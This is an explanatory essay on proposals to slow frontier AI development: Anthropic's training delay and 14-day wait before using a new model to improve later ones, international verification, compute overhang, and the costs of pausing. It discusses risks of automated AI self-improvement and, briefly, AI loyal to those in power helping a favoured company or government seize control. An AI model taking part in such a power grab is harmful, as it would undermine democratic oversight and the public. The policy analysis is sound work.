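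On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and that it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no security incident prompted the decision. The company used the time to move staff to security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Small-scale research continued, so Anthropic delayed its next large model without stopping the feedback.

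The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, though it can use the model for safety and security research in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this wait hopelessly short. Even if, as he assumes, six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the dangerous stage, six waits would total only 84 days. He compares the policy to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop.

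These delays show that a leading company can voluntarily slow down for weeks, but not that companies would accept the year or two that Amodei wants. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's share price rose that day, so investors didn't punish the announcement, though the price had fallen the week before.

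Other leaders have also asked for limits. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each new threshold. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The White House had supported outside evaluators in its voluntary September accord. Congress may be more receptive after large Democratic gains in the midterm elections, according to The Business Times.

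Mowshowitz reports that Christiano has gone further and called for a pause until security and the alignment of AI with human intentions are in a much better state. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

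### Would rivals simply carry on?

If one American company waited 60 days with each new model and its competitors didn't, the four-month delay could cause it to lose the lead. Less careful developers might then be ahead, and the world would have gained little time. Applying the same rule to all US companies would remove this problem within the US.

It would leave the problem of rivals abroad. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, but estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up. A four-month delay would fit within that year, while Amodei's year or two would use up all of it or more. He supports three bills to tighten export controls on advanced technology, including AI chips. Tighter controls could slow foreign rivals and give the United States more time to spend on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei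 does, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier much further itself.

A delay longer than the lead would therefore need an agreement with the rival, most likely China. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help build trust but doesn't let either side inspect the other.

### Could countries check that others were slowing down?

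Amodei warns that an authoritarian government might sign an agreement and secretly break it. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause on training frontier AI at a conference in November. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Hodak's objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a short agreement. Leading models now need enormous data centres, so inspectors could focus on a limited number of sites. But if algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 33,000 next year and about 1,200 after four years. Slowing research would slow this trend, but a long ban would still have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips.

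The pause that is easiest to verify would waste much of the time it gained. Gan cites research suggesting that inspectors can detect large amounts of computing and distinguish training from inference, which would let them check a pause in which every chip served customers. It is much harder to distinguish safety research from research on stronger models, since both involve training and testing AI. Yet in Gan's model, safety knowledge grows about 2.2 times as fast as usual if the research chips are moved to safety, and only half as fast as usual if every chip serves customers.

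Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools before they need them. They also propose that countries negotiate agreements against destabilising AI development and make clear whether they would deter one another from scaling up automated research. They cite the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) for all three proposals. A treaty that relied on the threat of retaliation would need especially good verification, because a false alarm could start the conflict the treaty was meant to prevent.

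### What if chips and ideas pile up during a pause?

Companies could keep buying chips during a pause, and researchers could keep thinking of better algorithms. When the pause ended, AI might advance much faster than before. In Gan's example, compute quadruples in a year, which makes research about twice as fast at any given level of AI ability. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could make takeoff very fast once the agreement ended.

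In Gan's model, a 12-month pause right at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety. Progress is faster after the pause, so the laboratory spends less time running each dangerous model, and this outweighs the added months with the first, fairly safe one. But the result depends on each new step being equally dangerous however quickly the laboratory takes it, which seems unlikely if people have less time to study each new model.

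The better answer is to limit the pace of capability research after the pause. Gan's schedule does this by giving that research a smaller share of the larger stock of chips, so that it continues at its original pace. Companies can use the remaining chips to serve customers or do safety research. An agreement would have to include this limit from the start, because a government could find it hard to impose one after companies had spent a year preparing to race.

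### Who would control the brake?

A government with the power to stop AI research could misuse it. Chan and colleagues warn that the government might slow every company except a favoured one, which could then gain a decisive lead. This would be especially dangerous if the company's AI was loyal to the people in power. A badly designed system for stopping research could therefore help bring about an AI-assisted coup.

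Narrow rules would reduce this danger. Amodei proposes that officials follow clear procedures before they stop a model's training or release, and that the law apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and victims to keep their right to sue. Courts and independent auditors could check whether a regulator treated companies equally, though they might be too slow if one company was advancing quickly.

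Sacks's charge of regulatory capture also deserves an answer, because large companies can afford audits that might ruin a small one. But a waiting period would most hurt companies whose newest models were much better than their previous ones, and those are the leading companies, which are asking for it. They may still benefit from a shared rule, because it would let them slow down without falling behind competitors.

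### What would people lose by waiting?

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades. Delaying the explosion would delay those benefits too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. If a treatment would save a million people a year, delaying it by a year would result in a million more deaths.

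Gan measures only the services customers lose and doesn't weigh them against the lower chance of catastrophe. His 4.1% loss over five years would include about half the value of the first two years. Patients who couldn't wait would lose far more than average.

A rule aimed at automated AI research would sacrifice fewer benefits than a general pause. Hospitals and scientists could keep using existing models, and a company could still offer a new model to customers during the 60 to 90 days when it couldn't use that model to build the next one. The main loss would be that better models arrive later. This loss is fairly small for a short delay, but it grows every month, and so does the amount of useful safety work needed to justify it.
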